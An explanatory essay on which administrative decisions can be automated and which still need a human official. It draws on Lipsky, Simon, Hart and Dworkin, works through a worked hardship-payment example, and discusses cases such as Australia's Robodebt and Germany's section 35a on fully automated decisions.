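# When automated decisions in public administration must keep a human decision-maker

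## Rules, discretion and the officials who apply them

Public bodies grant pensions and benefits, assess tax, set the hours of care an elderly person will receive and issue permits. Officials once made nearly all of these decisions about individuals by hand. Software now does part of the work in many agencies, and in some kinds of case it does all of it. Which decisions still need an official depends partly on the law and partly on two older bodies of research, one about how front-line officials work and one about how people make decisions when time and information are short.

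Administrative decisions differ in how much judgment they require. Suppose a statute raises the state pension by a fixed weekly sum from the day a pensioner turns 80. The pension office has every pensioner's date of birth. Only one result is lawful when the day comes, and any competent clerk with that record will reach it. Now suppose a teacher reports bruises on a six-year-old, and a child protection agency has to decide whether the child is safe at home. A caseworker visits, talks to parents who may be frightened or lying, reads the doctor's note and forms a view. Competent caseworkers can disagree, and later events may never show who was right.

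Each case ends in an *administrative decision*, a public body's binding decision about a particular person's right, duty or benefit. The pension increase follows from a *formal rule*, whose conditions an official can check against recorded facts and which then fixes the outcome. The child's case involves both evaluative judgement and discretion, which everyday speech does not separate. The caseworker exercises *evaluative judgement* when she decides whether a vague legal term, such as "safe" or "significant harm", fits what she has seen. If she finds the child unsafe, the law may then let the agency choose between helping the family at home, supervising them more closely and trying to place the child elsewhere. *Discretion*, in the strict sense, is this legal power to choose between lawful outcomes once the facts are clear. Either can occur without the other. For example, a benefits officer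 who must accept every late claim that comes with a "reasonable" excuse has to judge whether the excuse is reasonable, but must accept the claim if it is.

Software can be used in either case in two ways. Under *full automation*, the decision goes out without any official considering the individual case. Under *decision support*, a system scores, drafts or recommends, and an official formally decides. Busch (2019), in *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a doctoral study of Norwegian officials, divided the range into three. At one end, computers only supply information and options. In the middle, a computer analyses the case and carries out a decision that an official may overrule. At the other end, nobody intervenes. The middle arrangement is hard to classify because the official can *override* the system, which means replacing its result with another in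 a particular case. But if nobody looks at the file before the decision goes out, the decision is fully automated, even if an official had the power to override it.

A *rule-based system* applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The pension increase, for example, needs a line or two of code, which a lawyer could check against the statute. A *learned model* is software whose behaviour comes from data, such as a program that scores families by their resemblance to past cases of abuse, or a large language model that drafts the caseworker's report. Nobody wrote down the conditions under which it gives one answer rather than another. The type of decision does not determine the type of software. An agency can apply a rule-based points checklist to the child's case, and it can use a learned model to read a date of birth off a scanned certificate.

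### Officials who make policy at the counter

The standard account of how officials use their discretion comes from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over their cases, such as teachers, police officers, welfare caseworkers, lower-court judges and public defenders. He called them street-level bureaucrats; a plainer name is *street-level officials*. He was largely interested in *de facto discretion*, the room for choice that officials have in practice, whatever the law provides. In 1969, the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis had already defined discretion broadly, as an officer's freedom to choose among courses of action and inaction within the effective limits of the officer's authority (cited in Goldsmith and Yang, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability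 and Discretion in Urban Governance*, 2026). A police officer who drives past a minor offence has used discretion in this sense, even if the statute orders an arrest.

Lipsky traced this freedom to the conditions of the job, the first of which is the caseload. Legal-services lawyers in the studies he drew on were responsible for perhaps 80 to 100 clients and worked actively for about a dozen. In one criminal court, an observer found that 72 per cent of cases took a minute or less. Lawyers with such caseloads have to choose which clients to work for, and they have no rule for making that choice. Hiring more staff helps more clients but leaves each lawyer as pressed as before. In Lipsky's example, five lawyers have 80 clients each and actively serve 20. If the office hires a sixth lawyer and accepts no new cases, the average load falls to about 66, but each lawyer still actively serves 20,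 because that is all a lawyer under that pressure can manage. In practice new cases do arrive, since people ask for a service more often once it is easier to get. Lipsky compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each added lane drew enough new drivers to restore the jam.

Vague goals further loosen the constraints on officials. Legislators who cannot settle a conflict often leave it in the statute for officials to deal with. Child protection workers in Washington state, for example, had to investigate cases and advise judges on whether to remove a child from its parents, while also counselling the parents, mainly as an advocate for the child. When the aims of a job conflict, a supervisor has no firm standard for judging a particular choice wrong. Most clients have little real alternative to dealing with the agency, and they react to the person deciding about them by getting angry,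 ingratiating themselves or holding things back. Their circumstances also seldom match the manual.

Writing more rules does not obviously help. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so extensive and changed so often that caseworkers could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose which of the others to apply. His best example of a failed rule comes from Boston, where in 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, tried to take assignments out of its staff's hands. Under the new rule, applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Staff who wanted to look after their usual clientele, elderly white tenants, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, and officials found the ones they wanted to find. Project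 managers did not report vacancies. On paper this was close to a formal rule, with conditions anyone could check, but it failed because the staff it was meant to bind controlled the facts used to apply it.

Officials also use their discretion to help clients. Veterans Administration hospitals could treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them later, and doctors listed many patients as expected admissions who were never admitted. When the agency began to allow ordinary outpatient care, one hospital enrolled 148 patients in the new programme within five months, while the old list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from the old list to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been stretching the exception to give the care they thought right. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on figures from one hospital, and nobody recorded the doctors' motives.

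This leads to his best-known claim, that street-level officials make policy. Each official has wide latitude in individual cases, and their decisions together make up what the agency does, even if nobody intends the overall result. Draft boards working under general federal regulations, for example, developed routines that tended to favour men from affluent families over men from working-class ones, though no regulation called for this. The pattern of the boards' decisions therefore describes conscription policy better than the regulations do.

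Lipsky argued that routines developed under pressure leave room for the prejudices of the surrounding society, and he thought much of the public's discontent with these services was well deserved. He still held that officials must keep their discretion, for three reasons. First, some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. No police officer, for example, could carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Second, some situations call for a response to the person. Uniform sentences might reduce inequities between defendants, but people also want a court to notice what is unusual about each defendant. Third, discretion supports officials' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the official holds the key to their well-being. The third reason may well explain why discretion survives, but it does little to show that the resulting decisions are good.

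Lipsky also acknowledged limits to his argument. He noted that officers who handle gun permit applications meet the public but exercise little discretion. His theory therefore explains little about them, or about the pension clerk. A later critique, *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management*, objects that he paid too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion themselves and shape the conditions under which front-line staff use theirs.

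Officials' own accounts may overstate how much discretion their work needs. Busch interviewed Norwegian judges and tax caseworkers, then surveyed 125 officials in agencies ranging from customs to food safety. Professional identity was the strongest predictor of how important the surveyed officials thought discretion was, followed by the complexity of their decisions. Busch read the results as support for the view that the nature of the work makes discretion inevitable. The ranking also suggests a more sceptical reading, that officials value discretion partly because they are attached to their profession. On that reading, an agency should examine the decisions themselves before accepting its staff's claim that they require discretion. Busch advised managers to fully automate services to which clients are simply entitled.

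### Good enough

Lipsky described street-level officials as making decisions under uncertainty, where they aim for a satisfactory solution because the best one is out of reach. He cited the work of the American social scientist Herbert Simon for this idea.

Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, begins with the complaint that writers on administration discuss how to get things done but give little attention to the choice that precedes any action. Ruhl (2023), in *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior*, credits the book with a model of human beings who make satisfactory rather than optimal decisions. Simon's 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, formalized the model. Simon called decision-making with limited information, time and computing ability *bounded rationality*. The phrase first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which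 reprinted the 1955 paper.

Simon's paper criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory. In one standard version, he lists every option and every outcome that might follow from it. For each option, he multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value to him and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the largest total. A caseworker who tried this would need the probability of injury under every possible arrangement for the child, and a single scale for comparing a broken arm with two years away from a mother. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

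Simon proposed a simpler procedure, which he called *satisficing*. The chooser divides the outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. His example was a man selling a house who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it, without working out whether a better one might come next month. Where several values are in play and have no common measure, the chooser sets a minimum for each and never has to trade one against another. This can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game. In two positions he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines when he searched for a clearly won position rather than the best one.

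So satisficing is often a sensible way to use a limited mind, but the standard for what counts as satisfactory shifts. Simon suggested that it rises when acceptable options are easy to find and drops when they are scarce, though a persistent searcher may look for new options first. One would therefore expect caseworkers in a district with few foster homes to come to accept placements, or home conditions, that they would have rejected elsewhere. Lipsky described much the same adjustment, with officials lowering their objectives until the job they can do looks like the job they ought to do. He thought their position was worse than Simon's model implies, because their caseloads leave them no time even to ask whether more information would be worth getting. Simon based his argument on common experience and his own "casual empiricism". Later researchers measured how much officials differ on like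 cases, an unwanted variation now known as *noise*.

Organisations can partly make up for their officials' limited attention. In *Administrative Behavior*, Simon treated standard practices as a way to save attention, because the organisation decides once how to handle a class of cases and officials don't have to work it out each time. With eligibility requirements, for example, a welfare caseworker can look at income, age and residence, ignore nearly everything else about the applicant, and keep her attention for the cases that do not fit. How well this works is disputable, since the people who write the rules have limited minds too. The essay *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) finds the book surprisingly positive about the rationality of organisations, and contrasts that optimism with failures at Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

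In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions, and management textbooks still teach the distinction. *Programmed decisions* are repetitive, and somebody has already worked out a specific way to handle them. O'Reilly's *How Does a Manager Make Programmed Decisions?* gives the example of a mechanic who damages a customer's wheel rim while changing a tyre. The shop has a standard response, perhaps a new rim at its own expense, and the manager applies it. *Non-programmed decisions* are too new, complicated or important for any ready procedure to fit. The pension increase is clearly a programmed decision, and the child's safety is mostly a non-programmed one.

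An organisation can programme a decision that the law leaves to judgement, so knowing that a decision is programmed does not settle whether a machine should take it. "Programmed" describes how an organisation handles a case, whereas a formal rule depends on what the law fixes. An office that treats every missed appointment as a refusal to cooperate has programmed a question that the statute may have left to judgement. Which decisions can be programmed also depends on the tools available. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) Simon argued that whether a problem counts as well structured depends partly on the power of the solver. A tax calculation that was too hard for a clerk with a ledger is routine for a computer. But his first requirement for a well-structured problem is a definite criterion for testing a proposed answer, and computing power does not supply one where the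 legal test is only whether a home is "safe".

### Two arguments that pull apart

Together, the two bodies of work make it harder to choose between an official and a machine. Lipsky gives two reasons to keep a person in the decision. Some cases arise that no instruction foresaw, and citizens want a person to pay attention to them. Goldsmith and Yang add an example of the harm that can occur without discretion. Mandatory arrest policies make police behaviour more predictable, even in cases where the arrest does harm. Simon gives reasons to distrust the official's judgement. A tired official with a hundred files stops at the first acceptable answer, and what counts as acceptable may depend on how many cases are waiting.

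But Simon's argument applies equally to anyone who fixes the answers beforehand. The 1955 paper ends with the point that a chooser's simplified model of the world differs from the world itself, and that these differences explain much of how organisations behave. A rule-based system is such a model, written by people with limited foresight before the cases came in. An official who meets a case the drafters did not imagine can at least see that something is odd. A learned model does not have the drafters' limits, but it has others, since its data may consist of decisions that overworked officials made by the routines Lipsky distrusted. Automation also does not remove the choices, many of which pass to the people who design the system. Goldsmith and Yang accordingly describe AI as redistributing discretion across an administration, whereas an earlier debate had asked only whether technology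 curtails or enlarges it.

One compromise is decision support, in which the machine proposes and the official decides. Simon's account suggests that an official who is short of time and looking for an acceptable answer will have little reason to look beyond the one on the screen. The tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking is called *automation bias*. An official subject to it may sign every decision but in practice leave most of them to the system.

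## Finding where a decision calls for judgement

An official's approval adds more to a decision when more questions are still open by the time the file reaches her. Most decisions combine points that any clerk could look up with one or two on which sensible people differ, so an agency that wants to know what software can do must examine each point separately.

An official establishes the facts, then interprets the legal terms, applies the conditions, chooses the outcome, and sets its amount or terms. The agency can divide the decision into these steps and ask at each one whether a formal rule settles the matter, so that anyone with the right records would reach the same lawful answer.

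### A hardship payment in five steps

Suppose a city makes a one-off hardship payment. A claimant must have received no more than £1,200 in the calendar month before the claim and lived in the city for at least six months. If she missed an appointment at the job centre in that month, she must have had good cause for missing it. Anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to £400, plus £150 for each dependent child. Recipients whose income rises above £2,000 a month within a year have to pay the money back, but the city may waive all or part of the repayment.

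The claimant is a warehouse worker with one child. Her employer cut her hours in March, and she claims in April. She missed an appointment on 12 March and explains that her dog had died the night before.

Payroll data show what the claimant earned in March, and the job centre's log records that she missed an appointment, but no database holds the reason she missed it. The official has to decide whether to believe her explanation, based on her word and perhaps a vet's bill. When the evidence is thin or contradictory, this decision still needs a person, even though it is neither evaluative judgement nor discretion, because it involves no vague term and no choice between outcomes.

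A record settles a fact only if it covers the right person and the right period. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes how Australia's "Robodebt" scheme relied on records for the wrong period. The law set benefit entitlement by the fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual earnings from tax returns, spread them evenly over the year and issued debt notices with no human oversight. The arithmetic was simple enough to automate, but for people in casual or intermittent work the averages bore little relation to what they had earned in any given fortnight. After a legal challenge, the government had to repay A$720 million and pay a further A$112 million in compensation.

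The agency should next examine the legal terms. A useful test is whether two competent officials who have read the same law and agree on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about whether a term fits. If they could, applying the term calls for evaluative judgement. They will not disagree about "calendar month". They will seldom disagree about whether someone has "lived in the city", though they may if the claimant spends her working week in another town. They will often disagree about "good cause". Considine and colleagues give the example of a pet's death, which may not excuse much if the claimant had only just acquired the animal, but may excuse more if it was a dog that had kept a person living alone company for ten years. Before classifying a term as vague, the agency should check whether a regulation or a binding court ruling has already settled the point. If a court has held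 that a close relative's funeral is always good cause, that part of the good-cause test has become a formal rule.

Applying the conditions then means combining the answers with "and", "or" and "unless". For example, a person might qualify if their income is under the limit, they have been resident long enough, and they either missed no appointment or had good cause for missing it. A program can combine those answers as reliably as any official, provided that somebody has answered each question properly first.

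The agency can begin classifying the choice of outcome by looking for "must" and "may". The city must pay a claimant who qualifies, so the official has nothing to decide at that step, but she does have a choice about repayment, which the city may waive. Courts occasionally read a "may" as a duty, so a word search cannot replace a lawyer. The same distinction applies to the amount. The law fixes the warehouse worker's payment at £550, but if she finds a better job in September and the repayment falls due, the city can waive all of it, some of it or none.

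The waiver is really a second decision, made months later on new facts, and it needs its own pass through the steps. The whole scheme then looks like this:

| Question | Step | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What did she receive in March? | Facts | Records for that month |
| Is that within the income limit? | Terms and conditions | Formal rule |
| Has she lived in the city for six months? | Facts and terms | Formal rule in most claims; evaluative judgement if her life is split between two places |
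| Did she miss an appointment? | Facts | The job centre's log |
| Why did she miss it? | Facts | An official's view of the evidence |
| Was that good cause? | Terms | Evaluative judgement |
| Does she qualify? | Conditions | Formal rule, once the answers above are in |
| Does the city pay, and how much? | Outcome and amount | Formal rule |
| Has her income since passed £2,000? | Facts and conditions | Records and a formal rule |
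| Should the city waive repayment? | Outcome | Discretion |
| How much should it waive? | Amount and terms | Discretion |

The good-cause question arises only for claimants who missed an appointment. If one claimant in ten did, the other nine claims need no judgement at the payment stage, apart from an occasional dispute about residence or evidence. Checking income before good cause also saves officials' time, because someone who received £3,000 in March fails the income test whatever her reason for missing the appointment. The agency can therefore send an official only the claims that depend on good cause, and ask the official to decide only that question.

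### Clear cases and doubtful ones

The residence condition has a formal answer for most claimants but needs judgement for a few. This is normal for legal rules, and the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the standard explanation. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not communicate rules to one another. He called these the core of settled meaning. Around the core lies a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard case but lack others. An official cannot classify a penumbral case from the facts alone, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers it.

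Hart later called this feature of rules their *open texture*. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he added that law can govern a large population only because most people can recognise most instances of a general category without further direction. The same fact makes mass automation possible. Nearly everybody's residence is a core case, so a system can determine it from a register of addresses.

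Hart's 1958 article also describes a mistake by judges that a system designer can easily repeat. A judge takes some features of the standard vehicle, for example that it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and treats them as the definition of "vehicle" in every context. The rule then covers an electric toy car that a child can sit in but not a bicycle, whatever the consequences for the park. Such a judge may say that logic compelled him. Hart replied that logic shows only what follows once someone has given a term a meaning, and the judge chose that meaning without considering its effects. A programmer who turns "has lived in the city for six months" into "has had a registered address in the city for 180 days" makes the same kind of choice for every future claimant. The choice may be a good one, but someone with authority over the scheme should make it openly,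 after considering homeless claimants and others whom the register misses.

Hart's American opponent Lon Fuller doubted that even the core of a rule was settled. In his example, local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from obvious that a rule meant for traffic excludes it. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains why this objection is more fundamental than another doubtful case would be. Fuller largely accepted the penumbra, but he disputed that language alone could fix a core without reference to the rule's purpose.

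Applying the income limit literally can produce absurd results. If the warehouse worker's employer pays February's wages late, on 1 March, and March's wages on time, the records show two months' pay in one calendar month. This puts her over the limit even though she is no better off. An official would notice the problem, and a program would detect it if its designer had anticipated it. That does not always help the claimant, because the law may require the official, like the program, to follow the plain words of the rule. The example suggests that an agency should give claimants and staff a way to report absurd results, even from steps it has classified as formal, so that a court or the rule's author can deal with them.

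### Unclear terms and open choices

Much legal writing uses the word "discretion" for both the good-cause test and the waiver power, although they sit in different parts of a rule. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, separates the preconditions for acting from the legal consequences. In his example, a health authority that finds rotten fruit in a shop must pick the best of several responses, such as closing the shop, imposing a fine or publicising the matter in the local paper. Whether the fruit is rotten is a precondition, like good cause in the hardship scheme, and the authority's response is a consequence, like the waiver.

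Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction in *The Model of Rules* (1967). If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion only in a weak sense. He has to use judgement, but the order sets the standard, and he can get it wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, he has discretion in a strong sense, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Dworkin noted another weak sense, in which an official has discretion simply because nobody can overturn the decision, as with some referees. An agency should not confuse this sense with the other two. The income calculation is formal and requires no judgement, whether or not it can be appealed.

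Good cause is a case of weak discretion. The waiver is closer to strong discretion, though a public body never has quite the sergeant's freedom, because it must use its powers for the purposes for which it holds them. Dworkin said that people could still criticise someone with strong discretion, such as the sergeant, for choosing stupidly or maliciously. Hart had taken a related view in a 1956 essay that went unpublished for decades. According to *H.L.A. Hart’s Lost Essay*, he saw discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule.

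The difference between the two grounds affects how decisions are reviewed and how software is tested. If two officials reach opposite conclusions on the same dog, at least one of them has probably misapplied the test, and an appeal body can often substitute its own answer. If one official waives half a debt and a colleague waives all of a similar one, both may have acted lawfully. A reviewer would look at their reasons and at whether the city treats like cases alike. Testers can compare a program's assessments of good cause with past appeal rulings, which serve as a rough answer key. Waivers have no answer key, so somebody in the city has to choose a policy and defend it.

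The distinction is less clear in practice than in the fruit shop example. Covilla reports that Spanish lawyers still dispute whether a vague precondition has one right answer or several that an official may lawfully adopt. German law widely accepts that officials have latitude over consequences, but accepts latitude over preconditions only in particular kinds of case. Its limit on fully automated decisions lists the two grounds separately. A lawyer who is unsure how much latitude "good cause" allows can still say that the problem lies in the meaning of a term. A better definition might reduce that problem, but it would not change the waiver power.

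An agency can often narrow an open step before deciding who should take it. *Discretion* (2013), the published text of Hart's essay, distinguishes why legal systems tolerate discretion from whether they must. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis defined discretion to include inaction and proposed three methods for removing unnecessary discretion and controlling the rest. *Confining* discretion means setting its outer limits. *Structuring* it means guiding how officials choose within those limits, for example through published criteria, written reasons and attention to precedent. *Checking* it means having someone else review the result.

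The city could confine the waiver by ruling it out for anyone who lied on the claim form. It could structure the waiver by publishing the factors that count, such as rent arrears or illness, and check it by having a second official read every refusal. It might also adopt a rule waiving the whole debt for anyone whose income falls below £1,200 again. Waivers for that group would then follow from a formal rule, and software could issue them.

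An agency has limited authority to make its own rules. If the legislature gave the city a power to consider each debtor's situation, a rigid internal rule may defeat the purpose of that power. McCann (2023) makes this argument about software in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, where he says that an algorithm does not itself exercise discretion but can fetter discretion that the legislature and the public expect somebody to exercise. A city that programs "no waivers above £300" is adding a rule that is not in the statute, and it needs to know whether it is entitled to do so.

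### Sorting whole tasks by discretion

Researchers in public administration have mostly studied units larger than the single step. Barth and Arnold (1999) wrote an early paper on machines that might one day go beyond their programming and exercise judgement as conditions changed. They considered how such machines would affect responsiveness, judgement and accountability in administration. These categories are useful for debating control, but they do not help a city sort its hardship claims.

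Bullock's *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy* (2019) offers a way to sort tasks. As Université Laval's *L’intelligence artificielle dans l’administration publique* summarises it, tasks low in complexity and uncertainty suit automation, while tasks high in both should stay with people. Examples of the first kind include traffic-light cameras and student loan applications, and examples of the second include the work of police officers and firefighters in confused situations.

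Complexity and uncertainty can both mislead when the question is legal. A tax assessment with forty interacting thresholds is complex, but a formal rule may still settle every part of it. The good-cause test requires judgement, though it takes only one line to state. Uncertainty is a better guide, since doubt about the facts often calls for a person. But even if the city had known everything about the warehouse worker's finances in September, it would still have had to choose whether to waive her debt, because the statute left that choice open.

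Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, use the term "artificial discretion" for AI that augments or automates administrative discretion. They recommend automation for tasks that need relatively little discretion, and decision support where tasks are less structured, data are scarce or outcomes are hard to define. They would judge each use by its effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political legitimacy. They also suggest automating where the quality of decisions varies widely between officials. This is in tension with reserving automation for low-discretion tasks, because officials are likely to vary most when applying terms like "good cause", which require enough discretion to justify keeping a person.

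*Risk Management in the AI Era* (Bullock and Young, 2020) turns the scheme into tables for managers. The tables class data entry and issuing licences or permits as low-discretion work, fit for automation. They class sentencing and placing children in foster care as medium-discretion work, fit for decision support and prediction. They class emergency response as high-discretion work, in which AI should supply new data and find patterns for the people in charge.

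The hardship payment does not fit anywhere in these tables. If the city treats it like a permit, software will make decisions that need judgement, such as whether to forgive a debt, and if the city treats it like a foster placement, officials will have to confirm by hand that £900 is less than £1,200. Permits are also hard to classify. Bullock and Young rate them low on discretion, while Young and colleagues list permit applications among semi-routine tasks that require some. Both are probably right about some permits, since one may depend on a fee and a date of birth and another on whether the applicant is a "suitable" person. Young and colleagues define their unit of analysis narrowly, as a single instance in which someone uses discretion to make a decision, which could be one step in a larger task. But their examples are mostly whole jobs, such as issuing a parking ticket or intervening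 in a domestic dispute.

Classing the whole payment as discretionary because it includes a waiver power is a common mistake, though it can look cautious. Under this approach, city officials handle every claim from beginning to end and can override the result at any point. They have no lawful discretion over the income limit, so letting them override it makes error or favouritism more likely, much as Boston's housing staff once declared emergencies for applicants they preferred. Income checks also take up time that officials need for deciding whether there is good cause.

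In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 to see what happens to public values when computers influence or replace officials' judgement. They write that the shift can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. According to *La discrétion numérique*, Université Laval's summary of the review, computers can reduce favouritism, corruption and the effects of an official's mood, and they leave a record of how a decision was made. They also allow less room for individual needs, and officials sometimes invent workarounds to get an unusual case through an inflexible system. Digital systems spread most easily where rules and goals are clear and the information is already structured.

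These findings make more sense applied to each step of a decision than to a whole service. When the step is checking a claimant's income against the limit, freedom from favouritism is nearly all she can ask for, and losing a sympathetic listener matters little. When the step is deciding whether she had good cause, she may need somebody to listen. The review cannot show how large either effect is, because it draws on few empirical studies, and it warns against generalising.

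All these frameworks lead to roughly the same advice, which is to use machines for tasks that require little judgement and people for tasks that require a lot. None of them measures how much judgement a task requires. Bullock's article is theoretical, and Bullock and Young say they drew the lines between low, medium and high arbitrarily, for explanation. None of these researchers had several raters classify the same tasks to see whether they agreed, or checked whether agencies that followed the advice made fewer mistakes. Young and colleagues admit they do not know at what level of discretion AI becomes less effective than people.

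Later research has grown quickly but has not filled the gap. *Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) reviewed 168 articles, yet *Automating street‐level discretion* (Northcott, 2025) still found it unclear how far digitalisation influences officials' discretion. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared health-insurance auditing with policing and concluded that the effect of AI on discretion does not rise or fall steadily as organisations become more computerised. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) sorted 21 empirical studies by sector and found that automation curtailed discretion most in labour-market services and least in policing. However, thirteen of the studies concerned welfare and health and only one concerned policing, so the ranking is weak evidence about the police. These findings do not allow an agency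 to infer from its sector alone where its decisions call for judgement.

### Judgements stored as facts

Employment services are a good place to try the step-by-step method, because they combine payments, advice and penalties. Considine and colleagues used Australia's plan to move most jobseekers to an online service from mid-2022 to ask which employment service activities a machine could take over and which would still need human judgement. Jobseekers assessed as "job-ready" would get a digital dashboard instead of an adviser. Software would write their job plans from preset rules, record whether they had met their obligations, and apply demerit points that led to sanctions at fixed thresholds.

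The article discusses trade-offs between efficiency and inclusion, and between consistency and personal treatment. It does not assess each activity in the service separately, but its evidence still shows fairly well which activities call for judgement. Considine and colleagues consider automated job suggestions cheap and low-risk, since a jobseeker can ignore a bad one. Benefit payments can be automatic where records suffice. In the Netherlands, a child receives an identifying number when the birth is registered, software prepares the claim for child benefit, the parents verify it, and an algorithm decides eligibility.

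The need for judgement is harder to locate in assessments. In Australia, a questionnaire feeds a statistical estimate of a person's risk of long-term unemployment, which largely determines how much help they get. The questionnaire relies on people to disclose problems such as mental illness, criminal convictions, addiction or violence at home, and many do not do so at first. Advisers used to learn of these problems in later meetings and have the person reclassified. Without those meetings, the first answer tends to go uncorrected. A person is needed here to draw out facts missing from the record, even though the assessment involves no vague term and the official does not choose the outcome.

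Sanctions raise the problem of good cause. The law may list illness or personal crisis as valid reasons for missing an obligation, but somebody has to decide whether a given misfortune is a crisis. Considine and colleagues think that fairness in these decisions may depend more on compassion than on consistency, though they concede that advisers often fall short of this ideal. They cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee (2018) in which people saw human decisions as fairer than algorithmic ones when the decision required evaluating someone's circumstances, even though the outcomes were identical. This finding is about whether people accept decisions, and does not show that officials judge good cause more accurately than algorithms do.

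An automatic demerit point can hide the judgement a decision requires. If a missed appointment triggers a penalty by itself, the system has in effect recorded that the jobseeker had no good cause, although nobody considered the matter. Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake on a large scale when its software turned discrepancies between records into findings of fraud. The error is hard to spot afterwards because a database stores a conclusion such as "Good cause: no" in the same way as a recorded fact such as a date of birth, and the next program to read them will treat them alike.

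Before automating a decision, an agency can look for data fields that contain a judgement. For each item a rule relies on, it can ask who or what produced the entry, and whether a competent person with the same evidence might have entered something else. In a hardship scheme, for example, "missed appointment, 12 March" doesn't depend on judgement, but "missed appointment without good cause" does, so it should reach the software only after an official has heard the person's reason for missing the appointment.

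## What the law reserves for a human official

Dividing a decision into steps shows which steps require judgement, but an agency also needs to know which decisions the law lets it automate. Legislators have used two main tests. The first allows a machine to issue a decision only if the law leaves the agency no room for judgement. Under the second, whether a human is needed depends on how seriously the decision affects the person and whether an official took a meaningful part in it. Agencies in the European Union often have to satisfy both, since national procedure acts may impose the first and EU data protection law imposes the second.

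### Discretion as the dividing line

German authorities have long used computers to help prepare decisions, and the country's Administrative Procedure Act has referred to such help since 1976. Section 35a, which covers full automation, was added only in 2017. According to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online edition of the act, the section allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

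Because of the first condition, section 35a does not authorise any system by itself. Another provision must allow full automation for that type of decision, so the lawmaker, not the agency, decides what to automate. A German city could not fully automate the simple claims in a hardship scheme just because they needed no judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration, found only a few examples in practice, notably broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration.

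The other two conditions only roughly match the distinction between discretion and evaluative judgement. An official has a *margin of assessment* when the courts will not fully review her decision on whether a precondition is met. German courts allow examiners this margin when they mark papers, for example, but fully review how officials apply most vague terms. An official deciding whether a claimant had "good cause" would therefore probably have no margin of assessment, even though a colleague might reasonably disagree with her.

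Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". Courts can review whether one exists, and the outcome may then follow automatically, but an algorithm cannot weigh the interests. Some scholars would read section 35a as barring automation of these decisions too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer concede with regret that its legislative history does not support this reading. Taken literally, section 35a would let a legislature automate the good-cause test. A claimant could still ask a court to correct a wrong answer, but no official would have to consider her explanation first.

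Some powers are formally discretionary, but the facts of a particular case leave only one lawful outcome. Automation may be lawful in such cases. Internal guidelines that require officials to use their discretion in a fixed way are a borderline case. If a city's guideline told officials to waive every debt owed by people with incomes under £1,200, German lawyers could disagree about whether any discretion remained.

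A decision that breaches section 35a is unlawful but usually not void. Courts may treat the breach as an error of form and, in some cases, disregard it. The authority cannot repair the automated decision afterwards and has to open new proceedings. If a machine issued a decision that required discretion, the decision may be void because it also lacks the weighing of circumstances that the law demanded.

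German tax and social-security decisions each follow their own code, because the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping separate codes when the general act was drafted. Section 155(4) of the Tax Code lets tax offices assess tax exclusively by automated means if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code applies a similar condition to social-security decisions in general, and neither section mentions discretion.

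Under section 35a, lawyers determine in advance which powers need an official, while a tax office sorts cases as they come in. A tax return goes to an official if a risk-management system flags it, staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for an official in a special section of the return. The tax administration keeps the risk system's criteria confidential. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider the tax and social-security wording more adaptable, since the set of cases that need an official can shrink as technology improves. This flexibility also makes the protection less definite, because taxpayers can read in a statute whether a power is discretionary but cannot easily find out why the risk system did not flag their return.

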